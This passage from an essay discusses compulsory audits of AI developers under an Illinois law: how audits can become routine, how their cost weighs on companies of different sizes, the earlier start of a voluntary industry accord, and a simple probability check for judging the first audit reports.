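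Audits can also become routine. An auditor may use the same checklist every year, and staff may learn which documents to prepare. The old audits in Gujarat show that paperwork can look acceptable even when the findings are wrong. Unannounced checks and random samples make audits harder to prepare for. Illinois requires neither, though it requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and explain their methods.

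It is harder to say whether compulsory audits favour large companies. A $2 million audit costs 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. Large companies also have more lawyers to influence the rules and more staff to prepare the records. But Illinois exempts companies with revenues of $500 million or less, so the smallest developers would pay nothing for audits. The burden would be greatest for companies just above the limit. Nobody has yet conducted an audit under the law, so there are no actual costs to compare.

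Voluntary schemes can start sooner than audits required by law. The Accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins. They could use that year to find out which records auditors need and which questions nobody can answer yet. Outsiders would benefit much more if the companies published what they learned.

The first Illinois reports will appear in 2028 at the earliest, and the number of material deviations they list will be a useful early test. Suppose auditors examine five developers, each with an independent 50% chance of at least one material deviation during the year. If the auditors find every deviation, all five reports would be clean only about 3% of the time. Five clean reports could mean that the developers were unusually careful, but the Gujarat case is a reason to check first who chose the samples and how precise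 the companies' promises were.
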